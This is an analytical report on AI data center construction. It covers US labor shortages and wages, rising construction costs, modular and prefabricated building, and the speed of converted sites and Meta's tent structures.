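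Data centers also compete with other industries for workers. BIC Magazine, which covers the Gulf Coast's industrial sector, reports that gas export terminals, chip factories and refineries need the same electricians, instrument technicians and pipefitters. AJC's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) reports that a lack of skilled workers limits how fast projects can go in Georgia, which had more data center capacity under construction at the end of June than any other state.

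A rich developer can shorten its own wait by paying more, but mostly by hiring workers away from other employers. Scotty Wristen, a master electrician in Abilene, told CNBC about a company that "lost 42 guys in one day" and said data centers pay at least triple what he can, according to Townhall's *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs* (2026). 凤凰网's *一天挖走42名电工、开出三倍高薪* (2026) points out that Wristen's figure of 42 is a secondhand account of another firm and that "triple" is relative to his own pay rates.

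### Wages and vacancies

Skillit, a hiring platform for construction workers, finds that data center jobs pay about 32% more on average than other construction work, or roughly $40 an hour instead of $30, according to Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*.

Overtime could explain much of the gap. An electrician who earns $30 an hour for 40 hours makes $1,200 a week. At $40 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, a 60-hour week pays $2,800 and a 70-hour week pays $3,400, or 2.8 times the $1,200. Travel allowances could account for the rest. Turner & Townsend lists overtime among the extra costs of accelerated schedules, but the UA.News coverage gives no figure for it.

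Electricians' average hourly earnings are rising by more than 7% a year, according to BIC Magazine. Across construction, 55% of the firms in the Associated General Contractors survey raised base pay for hourly workers more than they had the year before. In the same survey, 81% of firms with openings for electricians struggled to fill them, the highest share for any trade.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 298,000 unfilled construction jobs at the end of September 2026, or 3.4% of positions, up from 2.4% a year earlier. Construction unemployment was 3.1% in August, compared with 4.1% across the economy, according to Contractor's *US Construction Sector Sees Steady Job Growth* (2026).

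The survey's most quoted finding is that 58% of firms that reported on the effects of data center projects say data centers have increased competition for skilled workers. AJC describes this as 58% of respondents, which makes the finding look stronger than it is. One passage limits the group further, to contractors who do data center work.

### Why construction costs rose 13%

US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026, more than twice the global rate and about three times the average of the past decade, according to a Turner & Townsend study of more than 500 projects in 62 markets (International Business Times, *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%*, November 2026). The firm's benchmark for a 60 MW project is $10.51 per watt in Dallas and $15.01 in Silicon Valley. Paul Barry, who leads its North American data center work, expects costs to rise another 6% to 10% over the next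 year.

The property firm Cushman & Wakefield's estimate supports the finding, putting the rise in data center construction costs since late 2024 at 21%, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* gave a rise of 5.5% for 2025. Compounded with the 13% rise, that comes to about 19%, though the 2025 figure covers only conventional air-cooled buildings.

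Wages probably explain only a small part of the 13% increase. If an hour of labor costs the contractor $100 including benefits, overtime and overhead, CSIS's figure of 10,000 hours per megawatt comes to $1 million, or about 10% of the Dallas benchmark. A 7% pay rise would raise the total cost by 0.7%, and even a 32% rise would add only about 3%. The $100 is an assumption, and CSIS may undercount the hours, but both numbers would have to be far too low for wages to account for most of the increase.

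Equipment prices and contractors' margins are more likely causes. Switchgear prices rose 60% between December 2021 and early 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield. Contractors are also raising their prices to cover the risk of finishing late. They can probably charge these higher prices, since only just over a quarter of the people Turner & Townsend surveyed thought their contractors had enough capacity for the work already lined up.

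### The 439,000 figure

News stories about data centers often mention a shortage of 439,000 construction workers. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, published that number on January 24, 2025, according to Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 439,000 Workers in 2025* (2025). The figure covers the whole US construction industry in 2025, including homes, roads and offices.

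The group's newest estimate, from January 2026, is that construction needs 349,000 new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. Its estimates had been falling, from 546,000 for 2023 to 501,000 for 2024, according to NCCER's *Construction Needs 349K New Workers in 2026* (2026). Its forecasts for later years are unreliable. In January 2025 it expected the 2026 figure to be 499,000, which is 150,000 more than it estimated a year later.

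The figure is an estimate of how many people the industry needs to bring in over a year, not a count of empty jobs. The model converts expected growth in construction spending into jobs, at about 3,450 per extra $1 billion, and also accounts for job openings, unemployment and retirements. Most of the need in 2026 comes from retirements, despite the AI boom.

The model also isn't suited to estimating data center labor. At the Dallas price, $1 billion buys about 95 MW, which would take about 480 person-years of skilled labor at CSIS's rate. That is a seventh of the model's 3,450 jobs. The two figures cover slightly different groups of workers, but a data center clearly spends much more of its budget on equipment than a typical construction project does.

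### A shortage of workers or of pay

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution calls the electrician shortage "quite dire" in Fortune (2026). Half of the firms in the Associated General Contractors survey said candidates lacked the skills or licenses for the job, which supports his view. People cannot become licensed electricians in a few months, however much employers offer to pay.

The opposing argument is that employers are short of workers only at the wage they offer. Data centers pay more and get their electricians, while homebuilders who can't match that pay report a shortage. The accounting firm Baker Tilly found that many builders scaled back their pay plans in 2025 because they had enough workers for their projects, according to Construction Owners. The trade groups that publish shortage figures also lobby for training money and easier visas, so they have a reason to stress the lack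 of workers over the level of pay.

Spending data suggest that the second argument has been mostly right about data centers so far. In October 2026, US spending on data center construction was running at $105.2 billion a year, about 94% more than a year earlier, while spending on all other construction fell 3.5%, according to Tin Tức's *Chi phí xây dựng các trung tâm dữ liệu* (2026). Adjusted for a 13% rise in costs, data center construction still grew by about 70%. Total construction employment grew by only 1.5% in the year to August, so many of the workers probably came from other projects.

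Data centers can't keep drawing electricians from other projects indefinitely, because electricians are a small part of the construction workforce and other projects will always need some. SemiAnalysis expects an electrician shortage to emerge in 2027. Its forecast assumes that labor per gigawatt stays about the same and doesn't account for the work that builders are moving into factories.

Political opposition could make the shortage of skilled workers come sooner. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for a statewide moratorium on data centers. The head of one land company that builds in Texas and Arizona told CNBC that developers would rush to finish projects before new limits take effect.

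### Training schemes and immigration rules

Meta, the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors, and the property firm CBRE run a training program called America's Workforce Academy. Meta and the trade group are investing $115 million in it. The Houston pilot began on November 2, 2026 and teaches groups of about 20 people for five weeks, according to BIC Magazine's *Powering the digital future*. One classroom running all year would train about 200 people.

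A five-week course can supply helpers and future apprentices, but not people who can wire switchgear unsupervised. Beginners also struggle on sites of this size. Boyd Worsham, head of the training organization NCCER, told AJC that data center jobs are overwhelming even for someone with 45 years in the industry. In the survey NCCER helped run, 83% of firms lost some of their new field workers within 90 days, so a training program has to train more people than it expects to keep.

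Immigration rules can change the workforce faster than training can. About 34% of US construction trade workers are foreign-born, roughly double the share in the overall workforce, according to The Bond Buyer. In the 2026 survey, 12% of firms said workers had left or failed to appear because of actual or rumored immigration enforcement, and 16% said their subcontractors had lost workers. Associated Builders and Contractors wants a visa system that responds to demand, which could bring in trained workers sooner than new apprentices could be trained.

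Immigration enforcement probably affects work on the building shell more than electrical work, although a late roof also delays the electricians. Immigrants make up more than 60% of workers in trades including drywall, roofing and plastering, according to Construction Owners.

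## Prefabricated and modular construction

A developer that can't find enough electricians near its site can move much of the electrical work to a factory elsewhere. Prefabrication means making any part of a building off site and delivering it ready to install. Modular construction is a type of prefabrication in which a factory builds and tests whole sections, such as a complete electrical room, and crews join them on site. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis counted more than 1,000 sites using either method, with over 61 GW of capacity. It expects modular construction to account for more than 30% of operating capacity by the end of 2028.

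Factories supply these levels, from smallest to largest:

- A skid is a group of machines on an open steel frame, already connected to each other. Airedale, a cooling supplier, sells a 2 MW coolant distribution unit this way, and the crew on site only has to connect two pipe loops and a power cable.
- A power module is an electrical room with its own walls and roof. It arrives with the switchgear, UPS and batteries already wired.
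- A prefabricated cooling plant comes as sections of chillers, pumps and pipes that crews join outside the building.
- A factory-built data hall is the inside of a computer hall: frames for the racks, with power lines, coolant pipes and network cables overhead. One from Schneider Electric holds up to 40 racks.
- A repeated building design is a standard block of power, cooling and computer halls that a developer copies from campus to campus. QTS builds in blocks of 60 MW, and the equipment maker Vertiv sells blocks of 12.5 MW.

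People often confuse modular construction with container data centers, which fit the computers, power equipment and cooling into a box the size of a shipping container. According to Jaggers in *AI workloads accelerate adoption of modular data centers*, Sun introduced an early one, Project Blackbox, in 2006. *Architecture for Modular Data Centers* proposed 20-foot containers that nobody would open for repairs, because spare machines inside would take over from broken ones. Containers suit small or remote sites, but the box fixes the layout and limits the amount of equipment. Large AI campuses mostly put modules inside or next to an ordinary building, although NVIDIA now has a container design.

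### One build, step by step

Engineers first settle the electrical design of the whole site. They can't design a module in isolation because they have to calculate the effects of a short circuit along the full path from the utility's line to the racks. This usually takes several engineers more than two months. They then freeze the design and issue one set of drawings to the factory and another to the site, where the foundations have to match modules the factory hasn't built yet.

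In the factory, workers start from a steel base, mount the equipment in a fixed order and add the cables and pipes. Inspectors check the work at each station. When the module is complete, technicians power it up and run it at its full rated load.

While the factory builds the modules, crews on site level the ground, pour foundations, dig trenches and prepare roads for oversized trucks. When the modules arrive, a crane sets each one on its foundation, and a crew anchors it and connects it to the power supply and cooling pipes. w.media's *The prefabrication revolution in data centers* adds that crews must install the modules in the right sequence and still test how the systems work together, including when one fails. Factory tests can't cover this because the utility line, generators and batteries are only connected to each other on site.

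*How Giga builds AI-ready data centers in 9 months* (Eusterman, 2026) gives a month-by-month schedule for Giga Energy, which makes the equipment and constructs the building. Design takes the first month, and the factory builds the modules in months 2 to 6. Site work overlaps with factory production and runs through month 7, and final testing takes months 8 to 10. Eusterman compares this with 18 to 24 months or more for the industry. The post is marketing and doesn't name a finished project. It also allows only one month for design and approvals together, so the permits and electricity supply presumably have to be in place before the schedule starts.

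### Why it saves time

Prefabrication probably saves the most time by allowing work to happen in parallel. In a conventional building, electricians can't start inside until the roof is on. A factory can build the electrical rooms while crews are still pouring foundations, or before the permits arrive if the developer is willing to risk the money.

Reusing a design saves engineering time because the developer can also reuse the drawings, supplier contracts and test procedures. EdgeConneX, a data center operator, told SemiAnalysis that with a common design, 30% to 60% of the permit drawings can be ready before engineers adapt it to a site. Repetition also helps with simple parts, such as the factory-made wall panels at Abilene, where each building used about 672. The factory made a building's panels in under 40 days, and crews put up 15 to 20 a day, which helped them make each shell weatherproof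 in under eight weeks.

Modules also reduce the number of workers a site needs. SemiAnalysis estimates that the electrical and mechanical work in an AI data hall takes about 12,000 on-site hours per megawatt, and that modules cut this to 4,500, with licensed electricians' hours falling by about 85%. The 12,000-hour figure may be too high, since CSIS estimated only 10,000 hours per megawatt for all skilled labor. But even a much smaller saving would help a contractor who is short of electricians. Some of the work moves to the factory, but total labor also falls because people work faster on a production line than on a building site.

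### A schedule with and without modules

SemiAnalysis divides the construction of a conventional 50 MW building into about 5 months of groundwork, 3.5 for the shell, 7 to 11 for fit-out and 4.5 for testing. The total is about 22 months if fit-out takes 9.

Modules could shorten the fit-out of a 50 MW hall from about 9 months to about 3.5 months. At 12,000 labor hours per megawatt, the hall needs 600,000 hours, or 40 weeks for a crew of 300 working 50 hours a week. If modules reduce the labor to 4,500 hours per megawatt, the same crew needs 15 weeks.

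The table assumes that modules shorten only the fit-out and take 12 months to arrive. All figures are in months after groundbreaking.

| Stage finished | No modules | Modules ordered 3.5 months before groundbreaking | Modules ordered at groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shell | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Modules on site | – | 8.5 | 12 |
| Fit-out | 17.5 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Testing | 22 | 16.5 | 20 |

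Modules save 5.5 months if the developer orders them early, but only 2 months if it orders them on the day work starts. In the second case the shell stands empty for 3.5 months.

SemiAnalysis estimates a larger saving of about 8 months, or 36%, for a project that uses modules wherever it can, which would cut the 22 months to 14. In this example, fit-out can account for at most 5.5 of the 8 months saved, so at least 2.5 must come from building the shell faster and shortening testing. Shortening testing is riskier than speeding up the shell, and SemiAnalysis warns that some six-to-nine-month schedules depend partly on cutting testing.

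Modules save a smaller percentage of the total schedule when permitting is included. SemiAnalysis adds 12 to 13 months for permits, which can't overlap with construction. The project then takes about 34.5 months without modules and 26.5 with them, a saving of 23%. Modules save no time if the building isn't on the critical path.

### Suppliers' claims

Suppliers advertise much larger savings. The table's sources are SemiAnalysis, Martucci's *Modular approach can speed data center construction by 30%* (2026), ABB's *Modular prefabricated solutions speed DC deployment*, Area Development's *JLL, InfraPartners Bet Prefab Can Cut AI Data Center Timelines* (2026) and an article by the manufacturer Mod42 in Data Center Post.

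| Supplier | Claimed saving | What the claim covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertiv (SmartRun) | up to 85% | Overhead power lines and airflow enclosures | SemiAnalysis |
| Schneider Electric | 60% | Power and cooling modules | SemiAnalysis |
| Vertiv (MegaMod) | up to 50% | Installing a module, compared with building on site | SemiAnalysis |
| Mod42 | up to 50% | Deployment | Data Center Post |
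| ABB | 30%, or 50% with a standard design | Construction | ABB |
| Flex | 30% | Construction | Martucci |
| InfraPartners and JLL | up to 22 months | The whole timeline | Area Development |

The largest percentage savings apply to the smallest parts of a project. Cutting 85% from a job that takes a few weeks saves less time than cutting 30% from the whole build. ABB gets to 50% by adding a 30% saving and a "further 20%". If the 20% applies to the remaining time, the total is 44%. The 22-month saving claimed by InfraPartners and JLL is as long as the whole conventional build in the example above, so it must include time saved before construction, for instance in design and purchasing.

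Flex's 30% is the most believable figure, because it covers whole projects and is close to SemiAnalysis's own estimate. That estimate comes from a model, not from timing finished buildings, and it is only partly independent, because SemiAnalysis thanks Schneider Electric, QTS and other companies that sell or use modules for their help. Jaggers, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, writes that most prefabricated data centers can be running within six months, compared with 12 to 24 months for conventional ones, but he is describing data centers that ordinary companies build for themselves, which are far smaller than an AI campus.

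### Projects with dates

The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer has the best-documented timeline. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, give these dates for its first phase:

- Crews began preparing the concrete base in the last week of November 2023.
- Trucks delivered the modular data center in parts on March 11, 2024, and crews assembled it in 24 hours.
- The team powered up the computer on March 26 and repeated the factory tests on all 168 of its chips.

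That is four months from the first site work and 15 days from delivery. But the manufacturer adapted a module it had already designed for another Bristol supercomputer, the site had power available, and planning permission took 8 weeks instead of the six months or more it would have taken in the city center. The first phase was also small, with a cooling plant of about 0.7 MW. The remaining 5,280 chips were still to come when the paper was written, so the project shows only how quickly a small module can start up.

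JUPITER, a much larger supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, took longer than planned. According to Schöne, in *Exascale computer Jupiter*, the research center there dropped a conventional building because it had become too expensive and would have taken too long. It chose about 50 container modules instead. TechSpot's *European supercomputer JUPITER will adopt a modular data center design* repeated the center's claim that this would halve construction and delivery time and bring the computer online in under a year. In January 2024, Helmholtz's *Next Milestone for JUPITER* (2024) gave autumn 2024 as the opening date, but by that November crews had finished the concrete slab and placed only the first containers. Schöne attributes the delay to the pandemic and technical problems. JUPITER went into service in early September 2025, according to Isermann (2025), in *Jupiter Supercomputer*, about 20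 months after the January announcement. The delay doesn't prove that containers are slow, but using them didn't prevent delays from other causes.

QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is closer in size to an AI campus, with a current phase of 420 MW. SemiAnalysis reports that QTS finished the steel frame about five months after groundbreaking and the building after about 11, though that may not include all the equipment. The simple design, with single-story halls and a steel frame that crews can bolt together, probably helped as much as prefabrication did. CloudHQ's two-story data center in Ashburn, Virginia, also used factory-made concrete panels and still took 18 to 20 months.

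Amazon's Project Houdini builds the inside of computer halls in factories. *Amazon's internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that this cuts the time to install servers from about 15 weeks to two or three, according to internal documents obtained by Business Insider. Amazon hadn't officially confirmed the project by late April, according to *Amazon's Project Houdini reported to be underway* (Shih, 2026). By July, SemiAnalysis reported early deployments in Texas and Indiana and a target of about 25 weeks from the start of construction to the first server room. These are planned times, not measured ones. Saving 12 weeks would shorten a 22-month project by about 13%.

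Accounts also differ on how much labor Houdini saves. Shopifreaks gives up to 50,000 electrician hours per data center, while SemiAnalysis gives more than 50,000 per module. The per-data-center figure is much more plausible, because 50,000 hours is 25 people working for a year, which is far too much labor for one 45-foot skid.

### Designs built around NVIDIA's racks

A module maker can work ahead of customer orders only if it knows what the racks will need. NVIDIA's reference designs provide this information for its own chips and cover the power, cooling and layout of the whole site. Schneider Electric works with NVIDIA on more than 30 of these designs, so a buyer can pick the one for its chips and get matching power and cooling modules.

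NVIDIA launched DSX, its blueprint for whole campuses, in October 2025 after testing it at a research center in Manassas, Virginia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces reference design for gargantuan gigawatt-scale Omniverse DSX data centers* lists Abilene among the sites that use it, but DSX can't have shaped Abilene's first building much, because that building was already running a month before the launch. Newer projects are better examples, such as the campus that the data center company Hut 8 is designing around DSX in Corpus Christi, Texas. Its customer will lease 704 MW of IT power, which would require about 56 of the 12.5 MW Vertiv blocks used in the design.

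In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced DSX POD, a container design for its new Vera Rubin racks. Each container holds seven racks with a total of 504 GPUs and weighs about 28 metric tons, according to Infobae's *Nvidia reduce de seis meses a 14 días el tiempo de instalación* (2026). The manufacturer installs the racks, cables and pipes and tests them before shipping. On site, crews put the container in place, connect it to neighboring containers and run a final burn-in. NVIDIA (2026) presents the containers as an option and expects conventional construction to remain important. Foxconn will make the first ones in Houston, and deliveries should start in early 2027.

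NVIDIA claims that the containers cut deployment from six months to "as little as 14 days" at a prepared site. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'*, this assumes that power, cooling and network connections are already in place. The containers therefore shorten the last part of the fit-out, not the construction of a data center. Isambard-AI's 15 days make the claim believable for a single container.

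Installing containers would take longer on a large campus. NVIDIA's model campus has 110,592 GPUs, which would fill about 220 containers. If a crew needs 14 days per container, 17 crews would need about six months to install them all. Crews can probably overlap some of this work, but the total time depends on how many containers the factories can ship and how many cranes and crews the site has. NVIDIA's 14-day figure doesn't account for these limits.

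### What limits the savings

Modules don't shorten the wait for the switchgear and transformers inside them, and they can make a late part more disruptive. If a module needs five major parts, each with an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is only 59%. A crew on site could install the four parts it has and add the fifth later, but a factory usually can't ship the module without it. QTS buys ahead to deal with this, and keeps about 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas for equipment with long lead times.

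Module factories also have backlogs. SemiAnalysis puts the lead time for Vertiv's modular products at more than 12 months. Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Siemens now favor large projects and require minimum orders. Smaller developers increasingly turn to contractors that assemble modules from other companies' equipment.

Road rules limit the size and weight of modules. In the US, a loaded truck needs no special permit if it is at most 102 inches wide and weighs at most 80,000 pounds, which leaves about 48,000 pounds for the load. A Schneider Electric power module for only 500 kilowatts weighs 50,000 pounds, and a 50 MW hall would need about 100 of them even without spares. NVIDIA's container, at nearly 62,000 pounds, would also normally need a permit. Permits for moderately heavy loads are cheap, but loads wider than about 16 feet often need a bridge review that takes 7 to 21 days in each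 state. The thresholds for review vary by state, so a module that passes through Virginia without one may need one in Ohio. Compass, another data center developer, avoids most of these problems at its campus in Red Oak, Texas, because Schneider Electric has a module factory next door.

Insurance could be a bigger problem for containers full of chips. SemiAnalysis reports that companies sometimes ship only one or two AI racks per truck because insurers won't cover more. Infobae cites estimates of more than $7 million for a Vera Rubin rack, so a container with seven would carry about $50 million of equipment. Unless insurers cover that much on one truck, NVIDIA's partners will have to ship the racks separately and lose some of the time saved by prefabrication.

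Modular projects also have to finalize their designs early, because a factory needs final drawings before it starts. On a conventional site, engineers can still change some details during construction. SemiAnalysis estimates that customizing a module adds about eight weeks. Finalizing the design early also makes it more likely that the equipment won't suit the chips that arrive later.

Quality is the most disputed advantage. Module makers expect more than 95% of inspection points to pass the first time, compared with 60% to 70% for work on site. Some operators and contractors told SemiAnalysis that modules have had reliability problems and haven't lived up to the claims. Repairing a failed module on site can use up the time saved by building it in a factory. Because modules share a design, one wiring error in the drawings could affect every module on a campus.

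## Converted factories, warehouses and crypto mines, and tents

Modules mainly shorten the fit-out. A developer can also save much of the time before the fit-out by moving into an existing building or putting up a tent.

### What an existing building saves

In SemiAnalysis's 22-month schedule for a conventional 50 MW building, groundwork and the shell take 8.5 months. A developer who starts with a sound existing building saves most of that time, and perhaps part of the 12 to 13 months for permits, because the site already has roads, drains and permission for industrial use. Fit-out and testing still take about 13.5 months, or 8 with modules.

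An old industrial building usually lacks several things:

- Cooling. Few factories or warehouses have pipes, pumps and outdoor equipment that can remove tens of megawatts of heat.
- Power distribution. The building needs new transformers, switchgear and cables, and often a larger grid connection.
- Floor strength. KIVI-TV's *Inside Meta's new Kuna data center built for AI* reports that racks at that Idaho site can weigh thousands of pounds. A ground-floor slab that once carried heavy machines can often bear them, but an upper floor may not.
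- Fiber. Buildings that work on the same job need very fast links. The network for Meta's Prometheus campus should carry about 22 petabits per second, according to Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*.

An old building doesn't shorten the wait for new equipment.

A working data center is the easiest building to convert because it already has power and cooling. Meta (2025) emptied five of its own data centers, which few companies could do, to make one cluster of 129,000 H100 GPUs "in a matter of months".

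### Why liquid cooling helps

In an air-cooled hall, the building is part of the cooling system because it needs space and ducts to carry large volumes of air to every rack. If the chips in a pair of racks draw 140 kilowatts and the coolant warms by 10°C as it passes them, cooling them takes about 12 cubic meters of air a second or 3.3 liters of water a second. Pipes can carry that much water through almost any building, so the walls and roof of a liquid-cooled hall mostly have to keep the weather out.

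Meta's older data centers had no such pipes when the company installed racks that each held 72 GPUs and drew about 140 kilowatts. For every two of these racks, Meta had to add four cooling racks to blow the heat from the liquid into the room's air, so two thirds of the racks did no computing.

### Factories and warehouses

xAI made factory conversions famous with its first Colossus cluster, in a former Electrolux plant in Memphis. In 2025 it did something similar with a warehouse for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's records show no computing capacity there in February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October, less than eight months later.

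The data center in Lordstown, Ohio, is a new building, though it is often described as another conversion. SoftBank bought the former General Motors car plant there for $375 million in August 2025. The next month it said it had broken ground there on a data center that would open in 2026, according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown joins $500 billion AI data center project* (2025). The Business Journal reported at the time that work inside the plant was to turn it into a factory for Stargate equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* (2026) dates the land clearing for the data center to October 2025, when crews removed a parking lot and a solar array in front of the old plant.

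The roof at Lordstown was mostly in place by the end of July 2026, and Epoch AI expects the site to have 214 MW of IT power in March 2027, about 17 months after land clearing. Abilene's first building took roughly as long. The March 2027 date is rough because Epoch AI inferred it from OpenAI's announcement that Lordstown and a Texas site could grow to 1.5 GW within 18 months.

In Dalton, Georgia, the crypto mining company Core Scientific converted a vacant factory that it bought in 2018. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) lists the site at 28 MW of IT power, about a quarter of one building at Abilene. Most factory conversions that rely on the existing grid connection are probably small, since few factories needed 100 MW.

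### Former bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers on cheap electricity, usually in plain sheds. The sheds are worth little to an AI company, but the grid connection can save it years of waiting. TeraWulf, which owns the Lake Mariner site in New York, says in *Our Sites* that it develops only sites with a "structural power advantage".

The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), *Coreweave Helios* (2026) and *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026), Baxtel's *Galaxy*, and Shih's *TeraWulf to host FluidStack in data centre* (2025). The Denton row starts with the conversion work rather than a lease, and the Lake Mariner row covers only the buildings that the cloud company Fluidstack leased.

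| Site | Start | First operation | Months | IT power reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | Conversion begins, November 2024 | May 2025, with 8 MW | 7 | 262 MW, July 2026 |
| Helios, Texas | Lease, March 2025 | Between April and July 2026 | 13 to 16 | 132 MW, July 2026 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Lease, August 2025 | By August 2026 | 12 at most | 42 MW, August 2026 |

Core Scientific's Denton bitcoin mine dates from 2021. In November 2024 the city let the company more than double its land and raise its power from 297 to 394 MW, according to TheEnergyMag's *Core Converts Denton Bitcoin Mine to HPC, Secures Expansion Capacity* (2024). The transmission upgrades were expected between 2027 and 2029, according to The Real Deal's *Core Scientific to convert bitcoin mining site to data center* (2024). Presumably the first buildings could open years earlier because the existing connection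 was enough for them.

Denton still needed a lot of new construction. Contractors lost 60 days in the summer of 2025 because rain and wind stopped them from pouring concrete, and completion slipped by several months, according to TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Installing the computers went much faster. The site went from a few racks in November to more than 16,000 GPUs by the end of December, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). The conversion took 20 months to reach 262 MW.

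The conversion doesn't look cheap either. Data Center Dynamics' *Core Scientific plans to upgrade Denton, Texas data center* reports a budget of up to $6.1 billion. That is almost $22 per watt for the 282 MW of IT power that Epoch AI expects in 2027, or twice Turner & Townsend's benchmark for a new data center in Dallas. The budget may include items that the benchmark leaves out.

Sources give different start dates for Helios. Data Center Map's *Helios Data Center* says Galaxy, the owner, signed a 200 MW deal with CoreWeave in November 2024, four months before Baxtel's date. The earlier deal was probably preliminary, but counting from it would make the wait 17 to 20 months.

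The next stage at Helios is a new building rather than a conversion. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Galaxy Helios Phase 2* (2026) lists its cost as $900 million and schedules work from March 2026 to February 2027. Galaxy also has 2.7 GW of additional power under study, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it before 2029. An old mine therefore lets a developer skip the wait only for power the site already has.

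Lake Mariner stands on the site of a former 700 MW coal plant. It has 500 MW of capacity and could expand to 750, according to Baxtel's *TeraWulf Completes Latest Data Center at New York’s Lake Mariner Campus*. The site still needed equipment, and Data Center Richness' *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project* reports that suppliers have delivered more than $290 million of liquid-cooling and electrical equipment. TeraWulf said the fifth building would have power by the end of 2026, but Epoch AI (2026) expects it to reach full operation three months later, based partly on how long the fourth building took.

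Apart from Denton's first 8 MW, these times are close to Abilene's 16 months from land clearing to operation. Converting a crypto mine mostly saves the wait for electricity, which none of these times includes.

### Meta's tents

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he didn't want his teams to "take four years to build these concrete buildings", according to Fast Company Middle East. At Prometheus, Meta instead stretches waterproof fabric over long metal frames, and calls each building a "rapid deployment structure". Each covers about 125,000 square feet, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase of the AI Boom*, and can hold about 30 MW of servers, according to Meta engineers in @Scale's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025).

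The power and cooling equipment arrives as factory-built modules. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports no backup diesel generators. Leaving them out removes one of the longest waits.

Air seems to carry much of the heat out of the tents, so they may not use liquid cooling in the way a converted factory would. The infrared video of Prometheus showed heat leaving through roof vents, and KIVI-TV reports that similar structures at Kuna use evaporative cooling. The chips could still have liquid cooling at the rack, as in Meta's older data centers.

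Epoch AI gives dates for three groups of tents at Prometheus:

| Tents | First sign of work | Roofs | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings 7–10 | Standing by January 2026 | By January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Buildings 16–20 | Land clearing, June 2025 | First by October 2025, all by January 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) |
| Buildings 22–27 | March 2026 | Five of six by May 2026 | July 2028 (projection) |

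The frames and fabric went up quickly, but the gas plants that power the tents took longer. Buildings 16–20 took about 18 months from land clearing to operation, two months more than Abilene's first building. Buildings 22–27 had most of their roofs after about two months but may now wait two years for their power plant, an estimate Epoch AI calls conservative.

Cleanview estimates that tents take half as long to build as the first five buildings at Prometheus, which took two to three years. Using city permits, it dates the start of construction on five tents to between April and June 2026, but ten tents were already standing that January. If the permits were from 2025, tents that opened in August 2026 took 14 to 16 months to build, which would fit the estimate. If the permits were for later tents, the estimate has much less support.

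Meta still uses the tent design. By July 2026, Kan and colleagues had counted 27 data centers on six campuses at Prometheus, and its planned capacity had grown from about 1 GW to more than 3 GW. Cleanview also reports tents at a Meta site in Tennessee.

### Whether Meta's other 2026 openings used tents

Epoch AI estimates that Meta opened sites in Rosemount, Minnesota; Jeffersonville, Indiana; and Kuna, Idaho, in June 2026. Together they added 508 MW of IT power and about 590,000 H100-equivalents that month, which might suggest a faster way of building.

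Meta's data centers in Kuna, Rosemount and Jeffersonville were almost entirely conventional projects that finished at the same time. Epoch AI's *Meta Kuna* (2026) dates land clearing to July 2022, 47 months before opening. Epoch AI's *Meta Rosemount* (2026) and *Meta Jeffersonville* (2026) date it to February 2024 at those sites, 28 months before opening. The design that Rosemount's council approved uses metal panels and precast concrete, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Rosemount City Council approves Meta data center project*. The evidence that Jeffersonville is conventional is less direct, but each of its two buildings has about 89 MW of IT power, three times as much as a tent.

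Kuna has some rapid-deployment structures, but KIVI-TV describes them as a smaller part of the campus. They are probably the two smaller buildings that Epoch AI saw under construction in March. Epoch AI's 152 MW estimate for Kuna covers only the two large buildings.

A better candidate is Meta's campus in Temple, Texas. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* (2026) reports that satellite images from February 2026 showed the outline of a third building with dimensions similar to those at Prometheus. A state filing gave its completion date as September 30, about seven months later. Epoch AI estimates that the building added 26 MW, the same as its estimate for one tent in Ohio.

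### What Meta gives up for speed

A tent probably won't last as long as a concrete building, but its fabric should outlast several generations of the chips inside. Coated fabrics for permanent structures typically last 15 to 30 years, while the chips may need replacing after about five.

Hail, strong winds and heavy snow threaten fabric more than concrete, and fabric is easier to cut through. Each tent and its computers are worth about $1 billion, by Epoch AI's cost estimates. Fences and guards can partly make up for the weaker walls.

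Poor insulation matters less in a tent full of servers than it would in an office. If a single layer of fabric lets through 6 watts per square meter for each degree Celsius of difference, and the air outside is 10°C hotter than inside, the roof would let in about 0.7 MW, or 2% of the heat the servers give off. The cooling equipment probably uses more power than that. Nine of the tent's 14 main switches feed servers, and three feed cooling and other mechanical equipment. If the switches are all the same size, the mechanical equipment could draw up to a third as much power as the servers, though it may rarely use that much.

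The most serious drawback of tents is lower reliability. Meta's conventional buildings get electricity from two main sets of switchgear, and a tent gets it from one. If the other set fails, three buildings depend on the tent's set, which can carry only two, so Meta may switch off the tent to protect the others. Overhead lines also feed the tent, and damage to one pole can cut its power. In 2025, Meta had to shut down a data center after an excavator hit a pole.

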